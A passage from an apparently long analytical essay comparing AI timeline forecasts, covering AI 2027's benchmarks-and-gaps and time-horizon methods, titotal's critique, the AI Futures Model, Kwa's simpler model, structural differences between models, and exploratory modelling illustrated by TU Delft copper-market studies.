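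The evidence for most of the other gaps is much thinner. For feedback loops, Lifland starts from RE-Bench, where models do better when they can make many attempts and keep the one with the best score. He guesses that losing this advantage would set them back 1 to 18 months. He multiplies this by 2 to 10, because real work can be much harder to evaluate than RE-Bench tasks, and then by 10% to 50%, because the earlier stages will already have closed much of the gap. He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the three ranges, and its answer of 0.8 to 45 months seemed about right to him. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of the three ranges gives about four months, but the table lists six.

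FutureSearch's median for the same gap is three times as long as Lifland's. Its forecasters noted that AI agents on RE-Bench check their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, but they expected this dependence on feedback to fade by the time the earlier stages were complete. They also expected an AI working without feedback to need enough memory to keep track of what dozens of colleagues want, whose goals change and often go unstated.

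#### Step three: allowing for AI that speeds up research

The gap sizes are in months at the 2024 pace, but AI systems will probably speed up the research that closes the gaps. Lifland estimates that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 40. Jurkovic estimates 5.5 times, with a range of 2 to 20. The simulation raises the speed gradually from a starting value v₀ to this final value v₁ as the share of the total gap already crossed, p, goes from 0 to 1. The forecasters intended to use the formula

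v = 1 + (v₀ − 1) × ((v₁ − 1) ÷ (v₀ − 1))^p

but a bug in their code meant that it calculated

v = v₀ × (v₁ ÷ v₀)^p

With v₀ = 1.1 and v₁ = 8.5, the intended formula gives a speed of 1.87 halfway through, but the code gave 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from compute, and that only the algorithmic half speeds up. With these values, Lifland's 42.5 months of progress would take about 28 calendar months under the intended formula and 22 with the bug. In the full simulation, the bug made the median date about nine months too early.

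The forecasters also halve the growth of compute from 2029 and slow the growth of the research workforce from about 2028, which makes the forecast later, since spending and hiring can't keep rising at the recent pace. *Comments on AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that even exponential progress at half the rate is implausible after 2028. The forecasters then move the forecast earlier by a quarter of a month to six months, because companies have models internally before they release them.

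#### The resulting dates

| Method | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Time-horizon extension, April 2025 | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| Overall judgement, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks-and-gaps, May 2025 | 2030 (2026–2095) | – | – |
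| Time-horizon extension, May 2025 | 2029 (2026–2052) | – | – |

The most likely year in Lifland's first benchmarks-and-gaps result was 2027, although his median was December 2028. The long upper tails pull the median later without moving the peak. A reader who sees only the peak will think the forecast is more aggressive than it is.

Lifland and FutureSearch used the same range for when RE-Bench would be saturated, so the four-year gap between their medians comes from their forecasts of what happens afterwards. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains FutureSearch's side and also treats the RE-Bench date as a rough point of agreement. It adds that METR's tasks compare models with competent people rather than with the best engineer at a leading company, so the trend on those tasks could overstate progress towards a superhuman coder.

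### Extending the time horizon instead

The second method in the same document starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and calculates when the trend will reach the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. It has no list of gaps and is structured like a top-down forecast, with time horizon in place of effective compute.

Lifland thinks an AI able to do six-month projects reliably could automate large coding projects. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people METR timed were not top experts familiar with the code. To allow for this, he raises the requirement on METR's scale to ten years, with a range of one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's requirement is 1.5 months. This method accounts for the missing capabilities with a higher threshold instead of a series of durations. Lifland gives it less weight because he would rather estimate the gaps explicitly.

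Measured in working hours, going from 15 minutes to Lifland's requirement of ten years takes about 16 doublings. Jurkovic's requirement is ten doublings away. Both forecasters put the current doubling time at 4.5 months. If that stayed constant, Lifland's requirement would be met in about six years and Jurkovic's in a little under four. The simulation then adds about four months for making the system cheap and fast enough, and moves the dates earlier to account for AI-assisted research.

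However, Lifland gives a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that growth is superexponential, meaning that the doubling time itself shrinks. In that case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

which never exceeds 45 months however large n is. Lifland's ten-year requirement takes 37 months on this curve. Raising it to 1,200 years, the top of his range, adds only about four more. The required time horizon is one of the hardest inputs to estimate, and on the superexponential curve it hardly affects the date.

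### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a long technical critique of the forecast. The forecasters answered in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025). They reject most of the criticisms but concede several errors, and they paid titotal $500 for finding them.

The main dispute is about the superexponential curve, which titotal thought had far too much weight given the evidence. The forecasters concede that their reasoning was underdeveloped and that one of their arguments was wrong, but they now think they should have given superexponential growth more than 45%. They argue that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and that growth must be faster than exponential to reach that with finite effective compute. They also expect the skills needed for very long tasks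 to overlap, so that an AI that can manage a thousand-year project needs little more skill to manage a two-thousand-year one.

The argument from infinite horizons is reasonable if task length means the time a person would take, as it does in METR's measurements. But it shows only that growth must accelerate at some point on the way to such an AI. It does not establish that acceleration had begun by 2025, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, rather than 2% less. Lifland's May 2025 update partly allows for this by treating the rate of acceleration as uncertain and making acceleration more likely at longer horizons.

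titotal also checked what the model implied about the past. With the faulty formula, the speed of research falls below 1 for dates shortly before the simulation starts, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down in the early 2020s. The forecasters traced the poor fit largely to the bug. With the bug fixed, the superexponential version fits past time horizons much better and the exponential version fits them worse. They admit that the good fit was luck, because they had not run this check before publishing.

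The forecasters also accept that they joined the parts of the benchmarks-and-gaps method badly. For example, they assumed the ceiling of the S-shaped curve for RE-Bench, and with a ceiling below 1.5 the curve would never have reached saturation. The simulation used each forecaster's own range, so the curve made the saturation date look more precise than the final forecast was.

The May 2025 update moved Lifland's time-horizon median from August 2027 to February 2029 and his benchmarks-and-gaps median from December 2028 to March 2030. The update drew heavily on suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. Its largest change was to give research diminishing returns, so that each doubling of cumulative research effort yields the same progress. Fixing the bug that titotal found then moved the time-horizon median to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from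 about 55% to about 30%. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a successor, the AI Futures Model.

The time-horizon method's median moved by 27 months, almost entirely because of corrections to the model rather than changes in AI performance. The new median is still well inside the original 80% range of 2025 to 2039, so that wide range was a better guide than the original median.

### A list of capabilities without a date

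Hendrycks and co-authors (2025) also list separate capabilities, but they use the list to measure progress. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They give equal weight, 10% of the total, to each of ten domains: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed.

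Nothing in the scheme suggests that scores rise at a steady rate, so GPT-4's 27% and GPT-5's 57% are a weak basis for a forecast. OpenAI released the two models 29 months apart, which works out to about one point a month, and at that pace the score would reach 100% in early 2029. But the early gains may have come from the easy domains. Because the total is an average, a model that still couldn't store long-term memories could score 90% and stay there for years. To get a date, a forecaster would have to estimate when models will reach the required level in each domain and then take the latest of those dates, allowing for correlation between domains.

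The list is still useful to a forecaster because it is broader than the gaps in *Timelines Forecast*, which are all about coding, and can show which capability is furthest behind. A forecaster could also score new models on it every few months to see which gaps are closing.

### Where lists of gaps go wrong

#### Gaps that nobody listed

An incomplete list can make the forecast too early. Under the sequence rule, the forecast is early by the missing item's whole duration, while under the parallel rule it is early only if the missing item is the slowest. *Comments on AI 2027* argues that this has happened repeatedly, because people have poor intuitions about what a task requires and discover new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. One respondent partly agrees, citing chess, which people once thought required general intelligence to play well, but adds that it was usually clearer with earlier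 benchmarks that solving them would fall far short of AGI.

The last item in Lifland and Jurkovic's list allows for unknown gaps. It makes up 13% of the sum of Lifland's medians, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. They have no data showing how large it should be. Lifland's experience is a reason to make it larger. He writes that he and others have repeatedly been surprised by how fast models improve on benchmarks with clear scores, and by how little difference this makes in practice. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. If a benchmark saturates that soon and the milestone still seems distant, most of the forecast depends on gaps the benchmark didn't measure.

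#### Gaps that close together

An error in the opposite direction is to count the same work twice. Training that helps a model finish longer projects probably also helps it handle larger codebases and catch mistakes without being told. Lifland and Jurkovic deal with this by estimating how much of each gap would remain after the earlier ones had closed. Lifland allows only 1.4 months for parallel projects because he thinks a model with the earlier skills would already have most of what it needs. The figure is not an estimate of how long it would take to teach today's models to handle several projects.

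The choice of rule also affects how much the forecasters seem to disagree. Their medians sum to 42.5, 32.6 and 74.6 months. If all the gaps closed in parallel, each forecaster's longest gap would matter most, and those are 18, 16 and 18.3 months, so most of the disagreement would disappear. These figures can't simply be used in the parallel rule, because each one assumes that the earlier gaps have already closed. The forecasters would have to re-estimate each gap from the present, and some of the later ones would then be longer. But reality could well be closer to the parallel case than to the sequence that the definitions impose, because companies don't wait for AI to succeed at long projects before they start reducing costs.

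#### Estimates that rest on judgement

Putting a number on each gap doesn't make the estimate better founded. Most of the 80% ranges in the table are wide, and Lifland's range for feedback loops runs from under a month to almost four years. Mistakes in an estimate can also go unnoticed. In December 2025 Lifland added a note that his reasoning about cost and speed had been wrong, and that correct reasoning would have given 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data, instead of 6.9 months.

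titotal concluded that people should not base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical reasons or empirical validation behind it. The *Response* counters that people can't avoid such decisions. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is already relying on some view of when AGI will arrive, and a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. That is plausible if the person treats the model as a way of organising guesses. It is less convincing if the charts and the code make the guesses look like measurements.

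Writing the guesses down lets others find the mistakes. Anyone can see that Jurkovic and FutureSearch differ sixfold on feedback loops and less than twofold on parallel projects, and can look for evidence about feedback loops. For now that evidence is hard to get. Lifland and Jurkovic defined each stage so that a benchmark could in principle test for it, but no such benchmark existed when they published the forecast.

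## What makes two forecasts structurally different

Two forecasts differ structurally if no setting of one model's parameters reproduces the other model's results across the conditions of interest. A condition is any development that might change the forecast date, such as a chip shortage or a breakthrough in long-term memory. To apply the test, an analyst chooses values for the first model's parameters, keeps them fixed, and checks whether its dates stay close to the second model's under every condition. If any set of values passes this test, the two models differ only numerically.

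A single matching date isn't enough, as the two invented forecasts for replacing a software engineer show. The compute forecast gave six years, and the abilities forecast gave four under the parallel rule, because month-long projects were the slowest item. If that item takes six years instead, the two forecasts agree, but only until something changes:

| What happens | Compute forecast | Abilities forecast |
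|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as expected | 6 years | 6 years |
| Training compute grows by 0.2 OOM a year instead of 0.7 | 12 years | 6 years |
| Developers solve month-long projects tomorrow | 6 years | 3 years |

The forecaster could lengthen the abilities forecast to twelve years to match the second row, but then it would not match the first. No list of durations matches both rows, because the abilities forecast has no input for compute.

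The sequence and parallel rules also differ structurally by this test, because saving a year on one of the faster abilities changes the forecast date under the sequence rule but not under the parallel rule.

Anyone using the test has to state the conditions, how close the dates must be, and which parameter values are allowed. If the only condition is that recent trends continue, most pairs of models will look equivalent. The test also has to be run in both directions, because a large model can often reproduce a small one but not vice versa.

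### Differences that are not structural

People can get different dates from identical equations. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, and Lifland each entered their own values. The model's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029 with Kokotajlo's values and late 2030 with Lifland's, a gap that comes entirely from the inputs. With Kokotajlo's values, the model also gave 2030 for the automation of all AI research, a year later than for coding because the milestone is harder.

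A model can also be more detailed without behaving differently. Suppose one forecaster projects spending, chips and algorithms separately while another uses a single growth rate for effective compute. If all three grow at constant rates, the single rate can match their combined effect exactly. If spending reaches a ceiling, growth slows partway through the forecast, and a single rate can't match that.

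### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model is hard to classify because it combines an extrapolated trend with separate capabilities. Its original headline milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The automated coder is somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder of AI 2027.

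#### From effective compute to a date

The forecasters enter the growth of training compute and the human workforce as fixed projections, while the model calculates the gain from better algorithms, which they call software efficiency.

Effective compute then determines the time horizon. The forecasters fit METR's trend and assume that each doubling of the horizon takes a certain amount of additional effective compute. If the first doubling takes d OOM and each later one takes g times as much as the one before, then n doublings take

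d × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹) OOM

The time-horizon method in AI 2027 used the same kind of sum, but in months. Going from a horizon of one hour to one working year takes eleven doublings. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first takes 0.4 OOM and each later one takes g times as much as the one before. If g is 1, growth is exponential and the total is 4.4 OOM. If g is 0.9, growth is superexponential and the total is 2.7 OOM. If g is 1.1, the doublings get harder and the total is 7.4 OOM.

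Finally, the forecaster chooses the time horizon that an automated coder would need and finds the effective compute at which the curve reaches it. The milestone arrives when effective compute grows to that level. A compute forecast uses the same arrival equation, but its compute requirement comes from the brain instead of a benchmark trend.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had become dissatisfied with using the time horizon this way. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) points out that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to set the required effective compute and now combine all three in a weighted mixture.

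Their favourite is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In a simple version, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The starting value is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2 gives an arrival date of May 2029, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

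The other new method fits the leading AI company's revenue to the capability of its models, then extrapolates to the revenue that the forecasters think an automated coder would bring in. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much compute a company devotes to serving customers.

#### How AI speeds up AI research

Software efficiency grows through a loop:

1. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI systems can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default. A ceiling above 100% means that AI eventually does every task, whereas with a ceiling of exactly 100% people would always have something left to do.
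2. Human coders and AI agents together supply coding labour. One task is a poor substitute for another, so the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest.
3. Coding labour and experiment compute, the computing power that a company uses to try out ideas, determine how many experiments it can run.
4. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, determines how much each experiment is worth. The research taste of AI systems also improves with effective compute.
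5. The experiments raise software efficiency, with each further gain taking more research because good ideas get harder to find. Higher software efficiency raises effective compute, and the loop begins again.

After the automated coder arrives, more coding labour helps less and less because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Research taste then matters most. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary.

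What happens next varies greatly between simulations. With Lifland's values in December 2025, improvements in taste alone made each doubling of research speed come faster than the last in 38% of simulations. In others, progress stalled until the company had more compute. In August the forecasters also began to simulate training runs explicitly, since a company has to train a model before it benefits from better software. This made the fastest outcomes less likely.

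#### Which parts are top-down

The forecast of when the automated coder will arrive is top-down. It is based on growth in effective compute and the level an automated coder would require, and doesn't include estimates of how long developers will need to fix AI systems' memory or get them to work without feedback.

The bottom-up part of the model divides AI research into coding and research taste, which improve at different rates, and divides coding into tasks of varying difficulty. Each component arrives when effective compute is high enough, and the model does not add up separate durations for them, so it is best described as a top-down forecast with a bottom-up account of how research accelerates.

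By this test, the AI Futures Model differs structurally from the benchmarks-and-gaps method in *Timelines Forecast*. If developers found a way for AI to work without feedback, a forecaster using benchmarks and gaps could remove that gap from the list and get an earlier date. In the AI Futures Model, the forecaster could get this result only by manually lowering a parameter, the required effective compute, to fit the discovery. Davidson's takeoff model is much closer in structure to the AI Futures Model, although its compute requirement is based on the human brain.

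### How the forecasts moved

The move from AI 2027's time-horizon method to the AI Futures Model gives a rough measure of how much structure can matter. With all parameters at their medians and superexponential growth in both, the date for a superhuman coder went from January 2027 to December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down this shift of five years:

| Change | Effect on the date |
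|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow | about 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year later |
| Less speed-up from AI before the milestone | about 2 years later |
| Experiment compute included as an input | about 1 year later |

Adding experiment compute is a structural change, because no setting of the old parameters would have slowed research when compute for experiments ran short. Much of the smaller speed-up is also structural, because the original method did not properly account for diminishing returns to research. But some of those two years came from the coding bug that titotal found, so three years is an upper estimate of the effect of structural changes. The split might also have been different if the forecasters had made the changes in another order.

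Since then the forecasters have revised their dates three times. The table gives their overall medians, which include adjustments to the model's output. In December, for example, Lifland added about a year and a half for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | 2030 | mid-2032 | – |
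| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The April revision changed only numbers. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explains that METR had released a new version of its time-horizon measurements and that new models had continued the fast trend seen since 2024. He cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

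In August, when Halstead joined, the forecasters added the two new ways to set the requirement and the explicit training runs. These structural changes moved the medians by only about half a year. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed on the structure but still disagreed widely on dates, with 90th percentiles of April 2030 and October 2070 respectively.

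A METR report on Anthropic prompted the November revision. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's values, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. In the model runs that match this speedup, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

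Outsiders can't check much of this evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, citing the risk of helping competitors. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), objects that forecasts built on METR's time horizon greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can finish. He points to internal OpenAI data, in which the 80% time horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than such forecasts imply. His objection is a good reason to distrust the time-horizon version of the model, but a weaker reason to distrust the November dates, which depend mainly on the estimated pace of progress at Anthropic, a company whose data he hardly uses.

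Lifland and colleagues also tried to work out why their model had assigned such a low probability to what happened. They considered different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but reached no firm conclusion about whether the structure was wrong or only the parameters.

### Kwa's simpler model

In February 2026 Thomas Kwa published a much smaller relative of the AI Futures Model in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His version has eight parameters instead of 33 and took him about 15 hours to build and write up. It consists of two equations:

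rate of change of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, C is compute and L is human research labour. f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and E is the effective compute at which that share reaches 50%. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute to research, β sets how quickly further improvements become harder, and v sets how quickly gains in capability turn into automation.

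People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so automation concentrates their labour. Each remaining task gets twice as much human labour if AI does half the tasks, and a hundred times as much if it does 99%. But α is only about 0.2 in the middle of Kwa's ranges, so a hundredfold increase in labour raises research output about 2.5-fold.

Kwa leaves out the time horizon because he thinks it is too poorly defined to support the forecast. He doesn't separate research taste from coding, and he allows no superexponential growth in capability for a given amount of compute. In his model, AI approaches 100% automation but never reaches it, and AI labour on one task can't make up for a shortage of human labour on another. He intended most of these choices to make the forecast conservative.

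The median date for 99% automation of AI research is 2032, and a rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. If AI can do three-eighths of the tasks in January 2026 and v is in the middle of its range, effective compute has to grow by a little over six orders of magnitude. Kwa assumes that software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, for a combined 13-fold, or 1.1 orders of magnitude, a year. At that pace, the milestone arrives in late 2031. The full calculation also includes faster research from automation, ideas getting harder to find, and slower compute growth after 2029, but these effects largely cancel out.

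Kwa concludes that the results of the AI Futures Model are fairly robust to simplification. His model shows that a date in the early 2030s doesn't require a time-horizon trend, superexponential growth or superhuman research taste. But he took his parameter ranges largely from other forecasting models and from asking around, so his model isn't independent evidence for that date. His milestone also differs from the AI Futures Model's, since AI that does 99% of research tasks still needs people for the rest.

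He goes further, claiming that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. This is too strong, because the variations he tried all share the same basic loop between compute, software and automation. FutureSearch's bottom-up forecast for AI 2027 had an upper bound after 2050 even for a milestone limited to coding.

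A structural difference between the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model shows when AI masters coding but its research taste stops improving. The AI Futures Model can represent this case, and its forecast progress slows as the company runs short of experiment compute. Kwa's equations can't represent it because they use a single number, f, for both skills.

The comparison is less clear for runaway progress. Kwa writes that his choices make superexponential growth impossible unless the inputs themselves grow superexponentially. But this depends on his parameter ranges as well as on his equations. If compute and human labour stay constant and AI already does nearly all the tasks, the growth rate of S is proportional to

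S^(α × v − β)

so growth accelerates whenever α × v is greater than β. Kwa's ranges allow α × v to reach only about 0.23, while β is never below 0.3. With a higher α or v, or a lower β, his model would show the kind of acceleration that he associates with the more complex one. Whether the models differ structurally on this point therefore depends on which parameter values the analyst allows.

### Structural choices written as parameters

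Modellers often deal with a structural choice by building both options into one model. They may add a switch, like the menu on the AI Futures Project's website for choosing how to set the requirement for an automated coder. Or they may add a parameter that turns one equation into another. Labour and experiment compute in the AI Futures Model combine in this way:

experiments = (a × labour^ρ + (1 − a) × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

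Here a is the weight on labour, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes labour^a × compute^(1−a), the form Kwa uses. The AI Futures forecasters' median for ρ is −0.15.

With equal weights and constant labour, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the number of experiments by 3.2 in Kwa's form and by 2.9 with ρ at −0.15, while a thousandfold increase multiplies it by 32 and 13. Unlimited compute gives unlimited experiments in Kwa's form but at most about a hundredfold gain with ρ at −0.15. Kwa argues that the ratio of labour to compute will change only 10- to 100-fold over his forecast period, so the choice of form has little effect on his dates. Over that range the difference is one of degree, and it becomes structural only under more extreme conditions.

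A parameter of this kind makes a disagreement easy to explore. In December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth of the time horizon with exponential growth and kept everything else the same, which moved the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the exponential version gave 2030. Someone who disagrees with him about the curve can see how many years that disagreement moves the forecast, and how much of the change depends on the current trend.

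The single number can also hide a structural choice. The factor g in the time-horizon formula can vary continuously from 0.9 to 1.1, but a finite amount of effective compute is enough for an infinite time horizon only if g is below 1. Kwa reports that varying g alone could move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, which is partly why he left the time horizon out of his own model.

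Changing the structure can also change what the other parameters mean. Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should have kept his other parameter values when he switched to exponential growth. The switch reflected a different interpretation of time horizons, so a user who moves the same slider might also have to change the horizon that an automated coder needs.

Forecasters who are unsure about a structural choice often assign a probability to each option and publish one combined distribution. If they assign half the probability to a structure that predicts a date around 2029 and half to one that predicts a date around 2034, the combined median may fall in 2031, a year that is unlikely under either structure. The median can also move when a forecaster changes only the probabilities assigned to the structures.

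Alternative methods within a forecast may also have more in common than they appear to. The AI Futures Project used uplift, revenue and time horizon to forecast when the automated coder would arrive. These three methods differ only in how they set the required effective compute. They use the same projections of compute and staff, and nearly the same account of how AI speeds up research. The project found it encouraging that all three led to similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. But if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, their account of how AI speeds up research was badly off, and the agreement between the methods did not reveal the error.

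Someone might object that the distinction depends entirely on how people write their models. A programmer can combine any two models into one by adding a parameter w that runs the first model when w = 0 and the second when w = 1. The structural difference is then only a difference in the value of w.

This is true of the combined model, but that is a third model, which contains everything in the other two. Combining the original two adds no inputs to either. The abilities forecast in the opening example still can't account for a shortage of chips, however the combined program labels it. Because the test compares results, rewriting a model in different symbols or on a logarithmic scale doesn't change the test's outcome.

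The objection does show that whether two models differ structurally depends on how their makers defined them, including the parameters and ranges they allowed. A forecaster who combines two models can keep the disagreement visible by publishing the dates for each setting of the switch alongside those from the mixture.

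## Deep uncertainty and exploratory modelling

A forecaster who starts from compute and one who starts from missing abilities disagree about what belongs in the model, so better data on chip prices won't settle their argument. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call this kind of situation deep uncertainty. Auping (2018), in *Modelling Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft), quotes their definition. Uncertainty is deep when analysts don't know, or the parties to a decision can't agree on, at least one of these:

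1. which model describes how the main forces shaping the long-term future are related
2. which probabilities to give the model's uncertain inputs
3. how to value the possible outcomes

A car insurer faces ordinary uncertainty: it can't tell which drivers will crash, but years of claims give it probabilities that most people in the business would accept. AI forecasters have no such record. They disagree about model structure, and even Lifland and FutureSearch, who used the same structure in the AI 2027 forecast, gave very different ranges for the same gaps. People can also disagree about how to value outcomes, which affects how they use a forecast more than the date it gives. Someone preparing for job losses may find a forecast that is five years too late much worse than one that is five years too early, while an investor may feel the opposite.

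### Models for predicting and models for exploring

Most modellers want to predict, so they combine what researchers know about a system into a single best model, resolving conflicts as well as they can. Steven Bankes's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (RAND, 1993) calls this consolidative modelling and contrasts it with exploratory modelling, which uses computational experiments to help people reason about systems that nobody understands well enough to predict. His *Tools and techniques for developing policies for complex and uncertain systems* (2002) criticises the usual practice of looking for policies that perform well in a best-estimate model. It argues that for some complex systems, no model simpler than the system itself can predict its behaviour in detail.

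Each run calculates a result from one full set of input values, and the result is conditional on them. In the invented compute forecast, a gap of six OOM closes in six years at growth of one OOM a year, whether or not anyone believes either number.

Exploratory modelling suits problems where researchers know enough to build several plausible models but too little to choose between them, as Auping, Pruyt and Kwakkel (2012) explain in *Analysing the Uncertain Future of Copper with Three Exploratory System Dynamics Models*. The analyst writes down the rival models and gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values. A program draws many combinations of these values, runs the models with them and stores the results. The analyst then selects the runs of interest, such as those in which an AI capability milestone arrives before 2030, and looks for the assumptions they share.

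Auping criticizes most exploratory studies for taking a model built for prediction and varying only its parameters. The runs then understate the range of possible futures. Cotra's Biological Anchors model, for instance, has no input for long-term memory, so none of its runs can include a delay caused by memory limits.

Trying every combination of inputs is usually impossible. A model with 31 inputs would need more than two billion runs even if each input had only two values. Analysts often use Latin Hypercube sampling instead. For 1,000 runs, the program divides each input's range into 1,000 equal slices, takes one value from each slice, and shuffles the values before combining them with those of the other inputs. The runs cover each input's whole range evenly but leave most combinations untried.

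### Why a share of runs is not a probability

Epoch AI's Direct Approach is a Monte Carlo forecast, made from many random runs. An exploratory modeller can use identical code, but the input ranges mean something different. A Monte Carlo forecaster chooses distributions that express how likely each value is, so the share of runs that reach the milestone by 2030 is the forecaster's probability that it will be reached by then. An exploratory modeller chooses ranges wide enough to cover what is plausible and usually spreads the runs evenly across them, without claiming that all the values are equally likely.

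Suppose again that the gap is six OOM, and that the modeller wants to know when the milestone arrives within six years. The share of runs depends heavily on how the modeller spreads them:

| How the runs cover the unknown growth rate | Runs that reach the milestone within six years |
|---|---|
| Evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 OOM a year | 50% |
| Evenly from 0.5 to 2.5 OOM a year | 75% |
| Evenly from eight months to two years per OOM | 25% |

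The first and last rows cover the same growth rates, but measuring growth in years per OOM instead of OOM per year halves the share. In all three rows, the milestone arrives within six years whenever growth is at least one OOM a year. Exploratory modellers look for results of this kind. The threshold is obvious with one input, but with dozens a computer has to search for it, using a technique called scenario discovery.

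Auping and colleagues plot how densely their model runs cluster around each outcome, but warn that this density cannot be read as a probability because they sampled the inputs uniformly and included switches between alternative assumptions.

Exploratory modellers still have to judge which values are plausible enough to include. If the range is too narrow, they will miss possible futures, just as they would with a bad probability. But deciding that growth of 1.5 OOM a year is possible takes less knowledge than deciding that it has a 12% chance.

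### Stories about the future

Narrative scenario planning is another way to consider several futures without giving them probabilities. In the intuitive logics school, associated with the oil company Shell, planners pick the factors that are both highly uncertain and important to the decision, then write a few stories about how those factors could develop. Other schools do attach probabilities to their scenarios.

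Two factors with two possible outcomes each give four combinations, while ten such factors give 1,024. People can't use more than a handful of stories, so scenario planners have to leave most combinations out. An exploratory modeller can run all 1,024, then write stories about a few, using the model to explain why each turns out as it does. The AI 2027 scenario is easier to picture than a table of runs, but it describes one path in detail, and readers have to guess how much would change if one of its assumptions were wrong.

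Running the combinations can also reveal a future that nobody would have written a scenario about. In a study of how the American shale boom might affect countries that export oil and gas, Auping found that most stakeholders hadn't thought falling oil prices were plausible until they saw the analysis.

### Three models of the copper market

The closest precedent for comparing the two kinds of AI forecast is a group of copper studies from TU Delft. They began when Auping, then a master's student, misunderstood his supervisors' request to use multiple models. The supervisors meant one set of equations with many sets of parameter values, but he built three different sets of equations.

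All three are system dynamics models. They keep track of stocks, such as copper in the ground, in warehouses and in buildings:

stock now = stock at the start + total inflow since then − total outflow since then

The flows depend on the stocks and on prices. When copper runs short, the price rises, companies prepare new mines and refineries, and some users switch to aluminium. Both responses take years, so the price can keep rising for a long time and then collapse when the new supply arrives in a market that needs less copper.

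The models share most of this supply chain, but they differ on demand and trade:

| Model | Where demand comes from | How copper is traded |
|---|---|---|
| Global top-down | World population and income per person | One world market |
| Global bottom-up | The sum of six uses, including cars, electricity networks and architecture | One world market |
| Regional top-down | Population and income in three regions | Each region meets its own demand first and exports any surplus |

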